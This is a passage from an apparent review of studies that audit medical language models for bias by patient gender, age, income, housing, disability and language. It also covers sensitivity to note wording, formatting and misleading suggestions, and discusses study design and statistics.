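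Fixed options can also create an apparent bias even if neither group has a meaningful link to the case, as *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) points out. This may have happened in Tsintsiper and colleagues' experiment, which forced guesses about patients' sex.

### Asking a model to write the case

In a variant pair, the auditor supplies the patient's gender. An auditor can also ask the model to invent a patient with a given disease and record which gender it chooses. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, did this for 18 diseases with two models that reason before answering, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times per disease and model, producing 36,000 vignettes, and compared the patients with published US figures.

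The models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reason before answering, but the share of women was still off by more than 20 percentage points for 10 of the 18 diseases with o3-mini and 12 with DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study by Zack and colleagues, which used the same method, found errors that large for 12 of the 18 with GPT-4. The share of at least one racial group was off by that much for 14 diseases with o3-mini and 16 with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 12 with GPT-4.

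A model can fail this test and still pass a swap test because the two measure different probabilities. With $g$ for gender, $D$ for the disease and $x$ for the symptoms:

$$\text{generated cases: } P(g \mid D) \qquad\qquad \text{swap test: } P(D \mid x, g)$$

Suppose 70% of patients with a disease are women, but when a model invents patients with the disease, 98% are women. If a vignette includes a decisive blood test result, the model may still diagnose the disease correctly in a man, because the result outweighs his gender. The model's exaggerated link between the disease and women could matter when the result is missing, or when a teacher uses the model to write practice cases and students see almost no men with the disease.

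The models may make these errors even if they have the right figures. Both models exaggerated whichever gender was more common among real patients. A model that writes the most typical patient every time would do the same, even if it could correctly state that 30% of patients were men. Docking and colleagues raise this possibility, and in a sample of 20 vignettes they found that DeepSeek-R1 chose patients because a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without using actual numbers. Asking the model directly for the percentage of women would help show whether it has the wrong figures or tends to write typical cases.

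Docking and colleagues didn't run a swap test, so their study doesn't show one model passing one test and failing the other. The closest comparison is between Zack and colleagues' results for GPT-4 and the DiversityMedQA results for its successors, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which showed no significant gender gap, but the model versions and diseases differed. Docking and colleagues recorded only the gender and race of the invented patients. An auditor could use the same method for age by comparing the ages in 100 invented cases with those of real patients.

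### From the answer to the patient

An exam question gives the model all the relevant facts at once and ends when the model replies. Real users choose what to mention, may ask further questions, and then decide what to do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much these differences matter. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK worked through medical scenarios written by doctors. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

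In Bean and colleagues' study, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario, but 66% to 73% of the time in conversations with participants. The participants then listed one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, which was worse than the control group. Information was therefore lost both when participants described the scenario to the model and when they used its replies to answer. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details.

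Exam scores didn't predict these results. On MedQA questions about the same conditions, a model could score above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients played by GPT-4o didn't predict the results either. They did better than the real participants, and their success in naming conditions on each scenario was unrelated to how well people did.

Bean and colleagues' findings matter for age and gender audits, even though they weren't studying bias, because any step of a conversation can create a gap between groups. Suppose a model gives the right advice 95% of the time when a user of either gender mentions a key symptom and 40% of the time when they don't. If 80% of women and 50% of men mention it, women get the right advice 84% of the time and men 68%. A paired audit would find no gap, because the auditor writes the symptom into both versions. The model could also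 ask older users fewer follow-up questions, or users of one gender could be more likely to ignore its advice. Since the participants were acting out written scenarios, even this study can't show how people of different ages describe their own symptoms.

People with medical training may lose less information. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with access to a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. But clinicians can also change the size of a gap. If they overrule a model when it underrates a man's chest pain but accept the same mistake about a woman, the model will contribute to unequal care even though it has no gender bias itself.

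Larger trials with real patients could measure such effects. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* compared clinicians who had an AI assistant with clinicians who didn't, in a trial that analysed 9,347 patient visits in 2025. Women made 56% of the visits. A rough calculation suggests that, for an outcome that affects half of all patients, a trial this size could reliably detect a difference between the tool's effects on women and men only if the difference was at least about six percentage points. That minimum could be higher because patients who share a clinician tend to have similar outcomes.

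### Why the method is still useful

An audit with 1,000 pairs can detect gaps of under three percentage points, costs far less than a trial, and puts no patient at risk. It also isolates the effect of the words the auditor changed, which a trial with real patients can't do. *Beyond Accuracy* describes its audit as a lightweight, reproducible way to find cases that need closer clinical evaluation. That is a sensible use for the method, although some of the cases this audit flagged were misleading because of contradictory prompts.

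An auditor also learns more when a model fails than when it passes. An auditor can show that a model is biased by finding one kind of case where the decision repeatedly changes with the patient's gender for no good medical reason, but showing that it is unbiased would require ruling this out for every kind of case, wording and task. Even if an auditor draws 300 vignettes at random from a large collection and finds no bias in any of them, up to about 1% of the collection could still be affected (with 95% confidence), and the auditor learns nothing about cases unlike those in the collection.

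In EQUITRIAGE's chest pain results, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in only 10, a split far too uneven to be chance. Nobody knows how many real patients this difference would harm, and part of it might be warranted. But the result gives doctors specific cases to review, which a hospital that checked only calibration would have had no reason to look for.

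Repeating an audit is easy only while the model remains available. By the time McCalla and colleagues wanted to check the effect of temperature, the two Claude versions they had tested were no longer offered. They had also reached one of the Mistral models through a name that always points to the latest version, so they can't confirm which model answered. Auditors should therefore record the exact version and keep every prompt and answer. They can then run the same pairs on a replacement model, starting with those that failed.

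## Patient characteristics that audits seldom cover

An audit can find only biases tied to characteristics that the auditor varies. Most of the audits described so far vary gender, race or age. Income, disability, housing and language also affect the care people get, but few auditors have varied them.

### Two lists to compare audits with

Health equity researchers use a checklist called PROGRESS-Plus. *Equity and specific populations* (Welch, Petkovic and colleagues, 2024) lists the PROGRESS characteristics as place of residence; race, ethnicity, culture and language; occupation; gender and sex; religion; education; socio-economic status; and social capital, roughly the people someone can rely on. "Plus" adds other characteristics, such as age, disability and sexual orientation. *The FAIR database* also counts features of relationships, such as having parents who smoke, and temporary situations,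 such as having just left hospital.

No audit could cover every patient characteristic that might matter. Welch and colleagues, who write for people reviewing medical evidence, say that assessing all of them is usually not feasible. They advise choosing which ones to assess with the intended beneficiaries in mind, because the characteristics that put people at a disadvantage vary by time and place.

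In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. It also protects patients with limited English, because regulators have long treated language as part of national origin. It does not list income, education or housing.

A 2024 federal rule applied Section 1557 to tools, including AI, that support decisions about patients. Starting in May 2025, it required hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use the protected characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. That duty is easier to apply to a risk calculator with ten named inputs than to a language model, which uses any characteristic that appears in a patient's notes.

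### How often auditors test each characteristic

Most studies of medical language models don't test for bias. Gupta, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Evaluation in Medical Applications of Large Language Models*, searched the literature up to June 2025 and found 757 studies that evaluated a medical use without assessing bias and 278 (about 27% of the total) that did assess it, most often by gender, race or age.

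*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* breaks down 24 studies published up to July 2024. The counts in the last three rows of the table come from the paper's descriptions of the studies.

| Characteristic | Studies that tested it |
|---|---|
| Gender | 16 |
| Race or ethnicity | 11 |
| Culture | 3 |
| Combinations of characteristics | 3 |
| Age | 2 |
| Socio-economic status | 2 |
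| Language | 2 |
| Disability | 1 |
| Sexual orientation | 1 |
| Religion | 1 |

These counts overstate the coverage, because several of the 24 studies have little to do with patients. One looked at recommendation letters, another at advice to students, and another at the adjectives Spanish-language models use for men and women. The only study of disability tested GPT-3.5, which showed bias when prompts gave no context and less bias when they did. Newer studies often cover the same characteristics. For example, Docking and colleagues tested reasoning models in 2026 but recorded only race and gender.

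Medical research had similar gaps before language models existed. *Does Consideration and Assessment of Effects on Health Equity Affect the Conclusions* (2012) examined 224 systematic reviews of treatments. Of these, 49% described the patients' sex and 47% their age, but only 4% described race or ethnicity, 3% socio-economic status and 1% education. Auditors of language models have paid much more attention to race than those reviewers did, but about as little to education.

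### The broadest audit

In April 2025, Omar, Soffer and colleagues published an audit in *Nature Medicine* that covered far more groups than most audits do. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, nine language models each read 1,000 emergency department cases in 32 versions with identical clinical details. Bellibatlu and colleagues count 31 sociodemographic labels, which leaves one version without a label as a control. The models had to decide how urgent each case was, what tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to assess their mental health. The audit collected more than 1.7 million answers.

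Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, summarises results from nine language models. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ labels, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often. They recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple tests.

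Several disadvantaged groups got more care, so undertreatment doesn't fully describe the results. More care can still do harm if it means an invasive procedure the patient doesn't need. Some of the extra urgency may be warranted, however. A homeless patient with pneumonia has nowhere to recover, which is a fair reason to admit them sooner, but it's much harder to justify ordering a scan because a patient is rich.

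Omar, Soffer and colleagues also reran 100 of the cases five times and found no significant difference between the runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure the instability floor, which is how often a model's decision for the same patient changes when the prompt stays the same. A model could recommend a scan for 30 of the 100 patients in every run but choose a different 30 each time, so the totals would match even though many individual decisions changed. This is a bigger problem for claims about how often a label changes one patient's care than for the main findings, which compare totals across 1,000 cases.

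Explicit labels in the prompts may have caused part of the effect. In their 2026 pain audit, Young and Matthews found that most models rated Black patients' pain very slightly higher when the prompt stated their race, and that the shift was weaker when only a name suggested it. They suggest, but did not test, that this happens because developers train models to respond with care to a stated protected characteristic. A model trained that way might also recommend a mental health assessment whenever the prompt includes the word "gay", whatever the complaint. The effect could be smaller in real notes, which often mention such details in passing.

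Mount Sinai describes the audit as a snapshot of how models behaved at the time. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) then tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, with 32 labels and an unlabelled control. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended mental health screening in every case, whatever the patient's symptoms, so it was responding to the label alone. GPT-4o recommended screening in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, so these figures don't describe its current models.

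### Income, education and insurance in Chinese models

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested three Chinese models (Qwen-turbo, Ernie-lite-8k and Baichuan2-turbo) on 19 emergency and outpatient cases. They varied five patient characteristics, each with two values: sex, ethnicity (Han or minority), education (primary school or university), income (low or high) and health insurance (yes or no). This produced 32 versions of each case. Each model answered every version 25 times, for 45,600 responses in total.

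Insurance had the clearest effect. The models recommended sending uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones, and the difference was significant in 16 of the 19 cases. That figure is an average across three models, and most of the difference came from Qwen. If the other two had shown no difference, Qwen's gap would have been 13.5 points. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the models turning away patients who might not be able to pay, as some Chinese hospitals do.

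Low-income patients were also 0.8 points more likely to get a referral, and minority patients 1.1 points more likely, but the direction of the ethnic gap varied from case to case. With this many responses, even a tiny average difference is statistically significant. But the 25 repeats of a prompt aren't independent evidence, and 19 cases is a small sample of medicine.

Education made a difference less often than sex, ethnicity or income. Changing the patient's education significantly altered how high the models ranked the correct diagnosis in three of the 19 cases, compared with eight for sex. However, education produced the largest gap in the study. In one outpatient case of anxiety and panic attacks, Qwen listed the correct diagnosis among its top three 98.3% of the time for patients who had only attended primary school, and 30.8% of the time for university graduates. Across all three models,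 the figures were 53.3% and 31.8%. Qwen accounts for all of that difference, because the other two models together were slightly more accurate for graduates.

The models had more trouble with education when they had to invent patients. In China, 22.2% of people with hepatitis B are highly educated, but the share was 92.4% among Qwen's invented patients, 85.2% among Baichuan's and 38.4% among Ernie's. Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that the three models consistently invented too many patients with high incomes and a good education. Their detailed results don't fully support this, since Ernie invented too many poor and less educated patients with high blood pressure.

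None of the five characteristics significantly changed how often the Chinese models recommended advanced imaging, although income did in the Mount Sinai audit. The two audits used different models, cases and languages, so it isn't clear which of these differences explains the disagreement.

### Housing, limited English and rural residence

Aljohani and colleagues tested whether housing, insurance or language changed how models triaged children in emergency care, adding one detail at a time to 352 visits. The table shows one model's results for housing, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

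| Detail added | Cases rated less urgent | Cases rated more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 64 | 2 |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 9 | 55 |

The flip rates in the two rows are similar, at 19% and 18%, but the changes run in opposite directions. Treating a homeless child as more urgent may sometimes be right. But in 64 cases the model treated a child with a stable home as less urgent than one whose record doesn't mention housing, and a stable home is no reason to do that.

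The family's language had little effect on the ratings of a fine-tuned model in the same audit. The model's rating changed in 19 cases when a sentence added to the record said the family needed an interpreter and in 22 when it said they spoke English, so adding a sentence probably mattered more than the language.

Young and Matthews describe another emergency triage audit, by Jarrett and colleagues, that judged the models' decisions against what happened to the patients. Homelessness, psychiatric history, substance use, age and frequent visits led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance didn't. Homelessness also had an effect in the Mount Sinai audit and the one by Aljohani and colleagues, though the effect across the three audits wasn't always to the patient's disadvantage. Insurance had a clear effect in the Chinese study but no harmful effect in Jarrett and colleagues'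 audit.

Prompt length can skew tests of limited English. "The patient speaks little English and needs an interpreter" is longer than "The patient speaks English", and the extra words could cause some of the difference in a model's answers. An early version of Bellibatlu and colleagues' tool had this problem, which they fixed by giving every patient the same set of details, with the same number of words for each value. So far they have used the language setting only in a small pilot. According to their table, none of ten earlier audits and test platforms varied limited English, although Aljohani and colleagues' audit, which isn't in the table, did. These tests change what an English prompt says about the patient and don't cover questions asked in another language.

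There is even less evidence on rural patients. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases* lists location and education among the factors linked to unequal nursing care, but few audits of medical advice vary location. McCalla and colleagues included it in their vignettes about eating problems, as did Wang and colleagues in their obesity comparisons. Location can also be a sound medical reason for different advice. For example, telling patients to come back if their symptoms get worse may be safe for someone ten minutes from a hospital but dangerous for someone four hours away.

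### Disability, gender identity and pregnancy

Doctors sometimes blame a disabled patient's new symptoms on the disability and miss a separate illness. An auditor could test a model for the same error by adding an unrelated disability to a vignette. For example, a man with stomach pain and weight loss needs the same investigations whether or not he has a learning disability. No audit described here has run this test across a range of medical questions.

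The closest evidence on disability is indirect. *EchoQA* (2025) tested models on questions about heart ultrasound reports and compared their scores across four groups of patients, sorted by neighbourhood measures such as unemployment, reliance on public assistance and the share of residents with a disability. This method requires no invented text, but a patient from an area with many disabled residents may not be disabled. The groups also contain different patients with different reports, so a gap in scores could arise because one group's questions were harder. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* mentions research with autistic people who used models to reframe negative thoughts about themselves. That research found that the models could help but risked treating non-autistic ways of thinking as the norm.

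The main evidence on gender identity is the Mount Sinai group's finding on LGBTQIA+ labels, which doesn't separate gender identity from sexual orientation. Young and Matthews also cite an audit by Pendse and colleagues that changed names, pronouns and descriptions across 39 demographic groups in 97 psychiatric training cases. Psychiatric cases are a sensible place to look for stereotypes, but they don't test whether a model gives a transgender patient good advice about chest pain or a drug dose.

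An audit that includes transgender patients would have to state each patient's anatomy and any hormone treatment as well as their gender, or use questions where neither matters, such as how to treat a broken wrist. Suppose a 25-year-old man has sudden pain low in his abdomen. If he is a transgender man, he may need a pregnancy test, but not if his uterus and ovaries have been removed.

Pregnancy affects so many medical decisions that auditors usually exclude cases that involve it. EQUITRIAGE excluded obstetric cases, Benkirane and colleagues left out cases on pregnancy, and Gourabathina and colleagues screened for it with a word list. These choices were reasonable for a gender audit, but they leave out pregnant patients.

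An auditor could instead write down in advance which answers pregnancy should change. A pregnant woman with a suspected blood clot in her lungs still needs a scan, so a model fails if it withholds one because of the pregnancy. If the scan finds a clot, she should usually get heparin rather than warfarin, which can harm the baby, so an answer that ignores the pregnancy is wrong.

The table compares the two lists with the evidence from the audits described here.

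| Characteristic | In PROGRESS-Plus | Protected by Section 1557 | Evidence from audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Many audits |
| Race and ethnicity | Yes | Yes | Many audits |
| Age | Yes | Yes | Several audits, little on children or over-75s |
| Limited English | Yes | Yes, through national origin | A few audits |
| Income and education | Yes | No | A few audits |
| Insurance and housing | Yes, through socio-economic status | No | A few audits |
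| Rural residence | Yes | No | Two studies |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Disputed | Mainly the Mount Sinai group |
| Gender identity | Yes, through gender | Disputed | Very little |
| Disability | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Religion | Yes | No | One study of older models |
| Pregnancy | Not named | Yes, through sex | None |
| Occupation and social capital | Yes | No | None |

"Disputed" means that administrations and courts have disagreed about whether the ban on sex discrimination covers the characteristic. Disability stands out because the law explicitly protects it, but audits have barely tested for bias related to it.

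### What developers' own tests cover

A hospital can't assume that a developer's bias test measures how a model treats patients. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than its earlier models, but the test measured political bias (Axios, *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025). In the same year, Omar and colleagues found no improvement in how GPT-5 responded to patients' sociodemographic labels. A model can become more even-handed about politics and still treat patients differently based on those labels.

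Google's researchers published a test on medical questions, EquityMedQA, but used it mainly on Med-PaLM 2, a 2023 model. Regulatory approval hasn't guaranteed a bias test either. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* cites a survey of AI decision tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, none of which came with an analysis of fairness across patient groups.

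### Why combinations are hard to test

Many patients belong to several of these groups at once, and a model may treat the combination differently from each characteristic alone, as the headache experiment found for age and gender. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. With two sexes, four age bands, six ethnic groups, three income levels, two levels of English and two disability states, each question has:

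$$2 \times 4 \times 6 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 576 \text{ versions}$$

An audit of 1,000 questions would include 576,000 versions, and running each version five times would take 2.88 million model calls. At one cent per call, that would cost $28,800 for each model, which a large developer could easily afford. Checking the questions would be harder, because a physician who spent one minute confirming the right answer for each version would need 9,600 hours.

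The results would also be hard to interpret. Comparing one reference patient with the other 575 would produce about 29 significant differences by chance. Most combinations are rare, so a real difference might affect very few of a hospital's patients.

Auditors can test far fewer versions if they give up some of the detail.

| Versions tested for each question | Number | Calls for 1,000 questions, five runs |
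|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 576 | 2,880,000 |
| Enough to include every pair of values | 24 | 120,000 |
| A reference patient and one change at a time | 14 | 70,000 |
| Ten combinations drawn at random | 10 | 50,000 |

Changing one characteristic at a time is the easiest design to understand. The 14 versions are the reference patient and one for each of the 13 other values. But this design can't detect a problem that affects only older patients with limited English, because no version has both characteristics. Bellibatlu and colleagues' tool deals with this by adding two specific combinations.

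Software testers often use the pairwise design, which includes every pair of values at least once. It takes at least 24 versions here, because each of the six ethnic groups has to appear with each of the four age bands. One of the 24 would describe an older patient with limited English. If the model gives that patient bad advice, the auditor still has to find out why, since each version contains 15 pairs. Changing the patient's characteristics back one by one would narrow down the cause.

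Random sampling is better for measuring average effects. Suppose each of 1,000 questions gets ten random combinations and the model answers each once, giving 10,000 answers. The table shows roughly how large a difference the audit could detect with 80% power, assuming the answers are independent and the model says yes about half the time.

| Comparison | Answers in each group | Smallest detectable difference |
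|---|---|---|
| Disabled and non-disabled patients | 5,000 | 2.8 points |
| Two ethnic groups | About 1,670 | 4.8 points |
| Effect of disability with good and with limited English | 2,500 | 5.6 points |
| Two complete combinations | About 17 | 48 points |

So the audit could measure single characteristics and some pairs well, but it would say almost nothing about one exact combination of all six.

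Combining characteristics in each version also makes better use of each answer than testing them in separate versions. The Mount Sinai audit and Liu and colleagues' study both used 32 versions per case. In a design like Mount Sinai's, comparing one label with the control uses only two of them. In Liu and colleagues' design, half of the versions describe an insured patient and half an uninsured one, so every answer helps to measure the effect of insurance. The same answers also help to measure the effects of income, education, ethnicity and sex. However, every prompt has to mention all five characteristics, which real notes seldom do, and the model may react less to each one.

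An auditor with a limited budget could first choose characteristics based on the patients a tool will serve, as Welch and colleagues advise for reviews. For an emergency department that treats many homeless people, housing combined with psychiatric history is a better choice than a random pair of characteristics. The auditor can then run a pairwise or random screen for unexpected problems. Anything the screen finds should be retested with new questions, because the largest gap among hundreds of comparisons is usually partly due to chance.

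## Robustness beyond the patient's identity

Patients differ in how they write about their symptoms, and clinicians differ in how they write about patients. Suppose a model gives worse advice when a patient's message contains typing errors or a clinician's note hints that the clinician doubts the patient. Groups whose messages and notes more often have these features will then get worse advice more often, even if age and gender have no direct effect on the model's answers.

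Such differences exist in real records. A 2024 review, *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, describes a study in which physicians' notes about Black patients had up to 50% higher odds than notes about White patients of containing stigmatising words, or phrases that question the patient's account. There is less evidence on gender minorities. In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) annotated 754 hospital notes, 366 of them about gender-expansive patients, partly because large-scale figures for this group were scarce.

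Let $r$ be the share of a group's texts that contain some feature, such as a doubting sentence, and $\delta$ the harm it does when it appears. A bar marks the average of groups $A$ and $B$. The gap in harm between the groups is:

$$r_A\delta_A - r_B\delta_B = \underbrace{(r_A - r_B)\,\bar{\delta}}_{\text{unequal exposure}} + \underbrace{\bar{r}\,(\delta_A - \delta_B)}_{\text{unequal effect}}$$

Suppose 20% of notes about White patients contain a doubting sentence, and the odds are 50% higher for Black patients, which means about 27% of their notes contain one. If the sentence lowers the chance of a referral by 15 percentage points whatever the patient's race, it reduces Black patients' average chance by about 1.1 points more than White patients'. A variant pair can't detect this gap because both versions contain the same note. It also can't detect the second term unless the auditor changes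 the wording and the identity together.

### Tone, typing and layout

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) applies nine kinds of edit to patients' messages, all meant to keep the clinical facts. Two change or remove the patient's gender. Two make the patient sound unsure or dramatic, which earlier research associates with female writers. The other five add exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or put the text in lower case or capitals. Some of these imitate the writing of patients with limited English or little experience of computers.

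Four models (GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med) answered messages from cancer patients and Reddit users. The table covers one question, whether the patient can manage at home. Each figure is a rate minus the rate for rerunning the original message, in percentage points, to account for the instability floor.

| Edit | Answer changed | Less care advised | Less care advised, wrongly |
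|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Unsure tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Swapping the patient's gender changed only slightly more answers than adding typing errors did. An auditor who compared the swap only with identical reruns would have attributed all 7.8 points to gender, although putting the message in lower case had nearly as large an effect. The swap also changed both men to women and women to men, so the 5.2-point drop in care isn't an effect of being a woman.

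Capitals matter because a model processes text as tokens, and a word in capitals usually breaks into different tokens from the same word in lower case.

The effect of tone is less certain because Llama 3 8B wrote the tone and gender edits and may have changed more than the tone, since the dramatic versions were the longest. The same model also extracted the advice from every answer. Simple scripts made the five formatting edits, so those rows are easier to trust. The last column counts only mistakes that reduce care. Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, so the edits must have corrected about as many answers as they spoiled.

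Gourabathina and colleagues also found that, after most edits, the models' advice on whether to see a clinician changed more often for women than for men, and the models more often wrongly told women not to go. When the edit added extra spaces, errors were about 7% more common for women. The pattern was similar when the researchers removed all mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed.

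The men and women in this comparison were different patients with different complaints, so the difference may not be due to gender. If women's messages described more borderline cases, any edit would change more of the model's answers to them. Adding the same extra spaces to a male and a female version of one message would show whether gender caused the difference.

In a second test, the models diagnosed 1,333 exam-style cases, some presented as conversations. Every edit lowered accuracy, by 5 to 9 points. In conversations of several turns, extra spaces lowered accuracy by 9.1 points and a gender swap lowered it by 7.4. Because such different edits led to similar declines, part of the decline may come from a processing step that all the edited cases shared. Where the unedited cases already showed accuracy gaps between men and women, those gaps mostly persisted after the edits.

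These models are now old, though the follow-up audit with ten physicians also found losses on somewhat newer ones.

### Misleading suggestions

Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, built a test called BiasMedQA from situations such as a patient arriving convinced of a diagnosis or a colleague having written a wrong one in the notes. They added one sentence suggesting a wrong answer to each of the 1,273 MedQA test questions. They used seven kinds of sentence, each based on a common error in doctors' thinking, such as relying too much on a recent case.

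GPT-4 scored 72.7% on the original questions. Adding a sentence saying that most colleagues favoured the wrong answer lowered its score by 14.0 points, but a sentence saying that the model itself had been confident in that answer lowered it by only 0.2 points. The sentence about colleagues lowered GPT-3.5's score from 49.7% to 23.9%, about what guessing would give. Warning the models about such errors recovered part of the loss.

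Some of the sentences that BiasMedQA adds fit the questions badly. In one, the hospital has been "using" the wrong answer for ten years, which makes sense if the answer is a drug but not if it is a disease. A model might ignore a sentence like that because it is nonsense, so BiasMedQA may understate the effect of a well-written suggestion.

Newer models vary widely on the same test. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini lost 1.9 points on average, while DeepSeek-V3 lost up to 25. They also measured gender and ethnicity gaps, but on a separate set of questions without misleading sentences.

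*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests models with false claims written to fit each question, such as an invented threshold for treatment. These claims lowered mean accuracy across 11 model configurations from 71.1% to 38.0%. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning abandoned 36.1% of its correct answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning abandoned 65.0%, although Gemini had scored slightly higher without the false claims.

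Random variation can't explain most of this. On average, the models abandoned 51.5% of their correct answers, and in 45.4% they switched to the wrong option that the claim supported. When the prompt contained a true statement supporting the right answer and false ones supporting all the others, accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no claims.

The most damaging claims were those presented as guidelines or hospital documents. A hospital may want a model to follow a guideline in its prompt, so some of this effect comes from behavior that is useful when the document is accurate. Clinical reviewers confirmed that the original answer still held in only 84.3% of the items they checked, so changing the answer may have been justified in some of the rest.

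A misleading suggestion matters for fairness if it reaches some patients more often or affects them more. A doctor might attribute a woman's chest pain to anxiety, or an older man's confusion to his age. BiasMedQA and MedMisBench use standard types of suggestion for every patient and report accuracy for all patients together.

### What the 87% figure counts

A much-quoted figure for bias comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) automated this testing for 15 models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their bias test used 415 clinical scenarios. Each model answered the original scenario before an AI agent altered it in four ways.

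| Kind of change | Scenarios in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| A sentence that nudges the model towards a conclusion | 81.1% |
| Emotional tone of the patient's account | 24.1% |
| Social label, such as ethnicity, income or housing | 24.0% |
| Language, dialect or politeness | 23.9% |
| At least one of the four | 87% |

A flip rate under neutral edits measures how often one edit, chosen in advance, changes the answer, but the 87% counts every scenario in which any of four edits did. This raises the total, since three edits that each change 24% of answers could together change as many as 72%. Most of the 87% also comes from the nudging sentences, which contain no information about the patient's identity.

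The agent used the model's first answer to choose each edit, and it tried to pick the one most likely to change that answer. The 24.0% for social labels is therefore probably higher than a typical label would produce. Physicians had also selected the existing scenarios most likely to expose unfair treatment, and Pan and colleagues kept the clinical details sparse so that biases could show.

According to the methods in the journal version, the researchers counted any change in the majority answer over five runs as bias, whether or not the new answer was worse. Taking the majority removes some noise, but they don't describe a control that used a harmless edit. They attribute the 81% to "cognitive or demographic cues", although in the table demographic labels alone changed less than a third as many answers.

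The study provides almost no evidence on age or on differences between men and women. The agent chose from 16 social labels, none of which was an age or simply "man" or "woman". The only labels that named a gender described Black transgender patients. The 87% is best read as the success rate of a determined attempt to change the models' answers. Such an attempt is useful for finding weak points, but its success rate is little evidence of how often patients would encounter them.

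### Doubt and blame in medical notes

A model can pick up judgements from clinicians' wording. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then replaced up to 21 phrases with ones that doubted, blamed or insulted the patient. For example, they changed a statement that a man "still has 10/10 pain" to say that he "is insisting" his pain is still a 10.

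Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1, chose among four treatment options. The least active option scored 0, the middle two scored 50 each, and the most comprehensive scored 100. All nine models tended to choose less care after reading the stigmatising notes. A single stigmatising phrase shifted their choices significantly, and more phrases shifted them further. Phrases expressing doubt reduced treatment the most. The effect was greatest for fibromyalgia, where no test can confirm the patient's account.

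More reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Having the models rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding worked less well, which suggests that they often failed to detect the wording that influenced them.

Some of Huang and colleagues' edits changed facts, although they say that only the framing changed. The vital signs and test results did stay the same. But in the neutral note for the sickle cell case, the patient "sometimes" needs more oxycodone than prescribed, while in the other he "frequently" overuses it. The neutral note also gives his reason for missing an appointment, which is that he now has to wheel himself three blocks uphill from the bus stop. The other note only calls him a no-show. A cautious doctor might reasonably respond to some of these differences. The scoring also counts more treatment as better, though the largest opioid dose isn't clearly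 right for a patient who has been asleep.

These objections apply less to the smallest edits, such as using "claims" instead of a plain statement, and they seem unlikely to explain why all nine models moved the same way in four conditions.

Each note came in 128 versions with different names, ages, genders and races. Identity influenced the models' choices far less than the wording did. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a heavily stigmatising note differs from the neutral one in many more places than a note with a new name and gender does. Still, a hospital that tested only the effect of identity could conclude that these models were fair and miss the much larger effect of wording on treatment.

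The published results don't show whether the wording harmed women more than men, or older patients more than younger ones. The design would allow these comparisons, and the raw answers are public, so someone could make them without running more prompts.

### Questions in other languages

*HealMed* (2026) translates the whole question into other languages, unlike the audits of limited English. It contains 1,000 medical items in each of nine languages, and two bilingual medical experts checked every translation. Fourteen models answered the items with fixed options.

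| Language | Average loss of accuracy against English, in points |
|---|---|
| German, Spanish, Portuguese | 2.1 to 3.8 |
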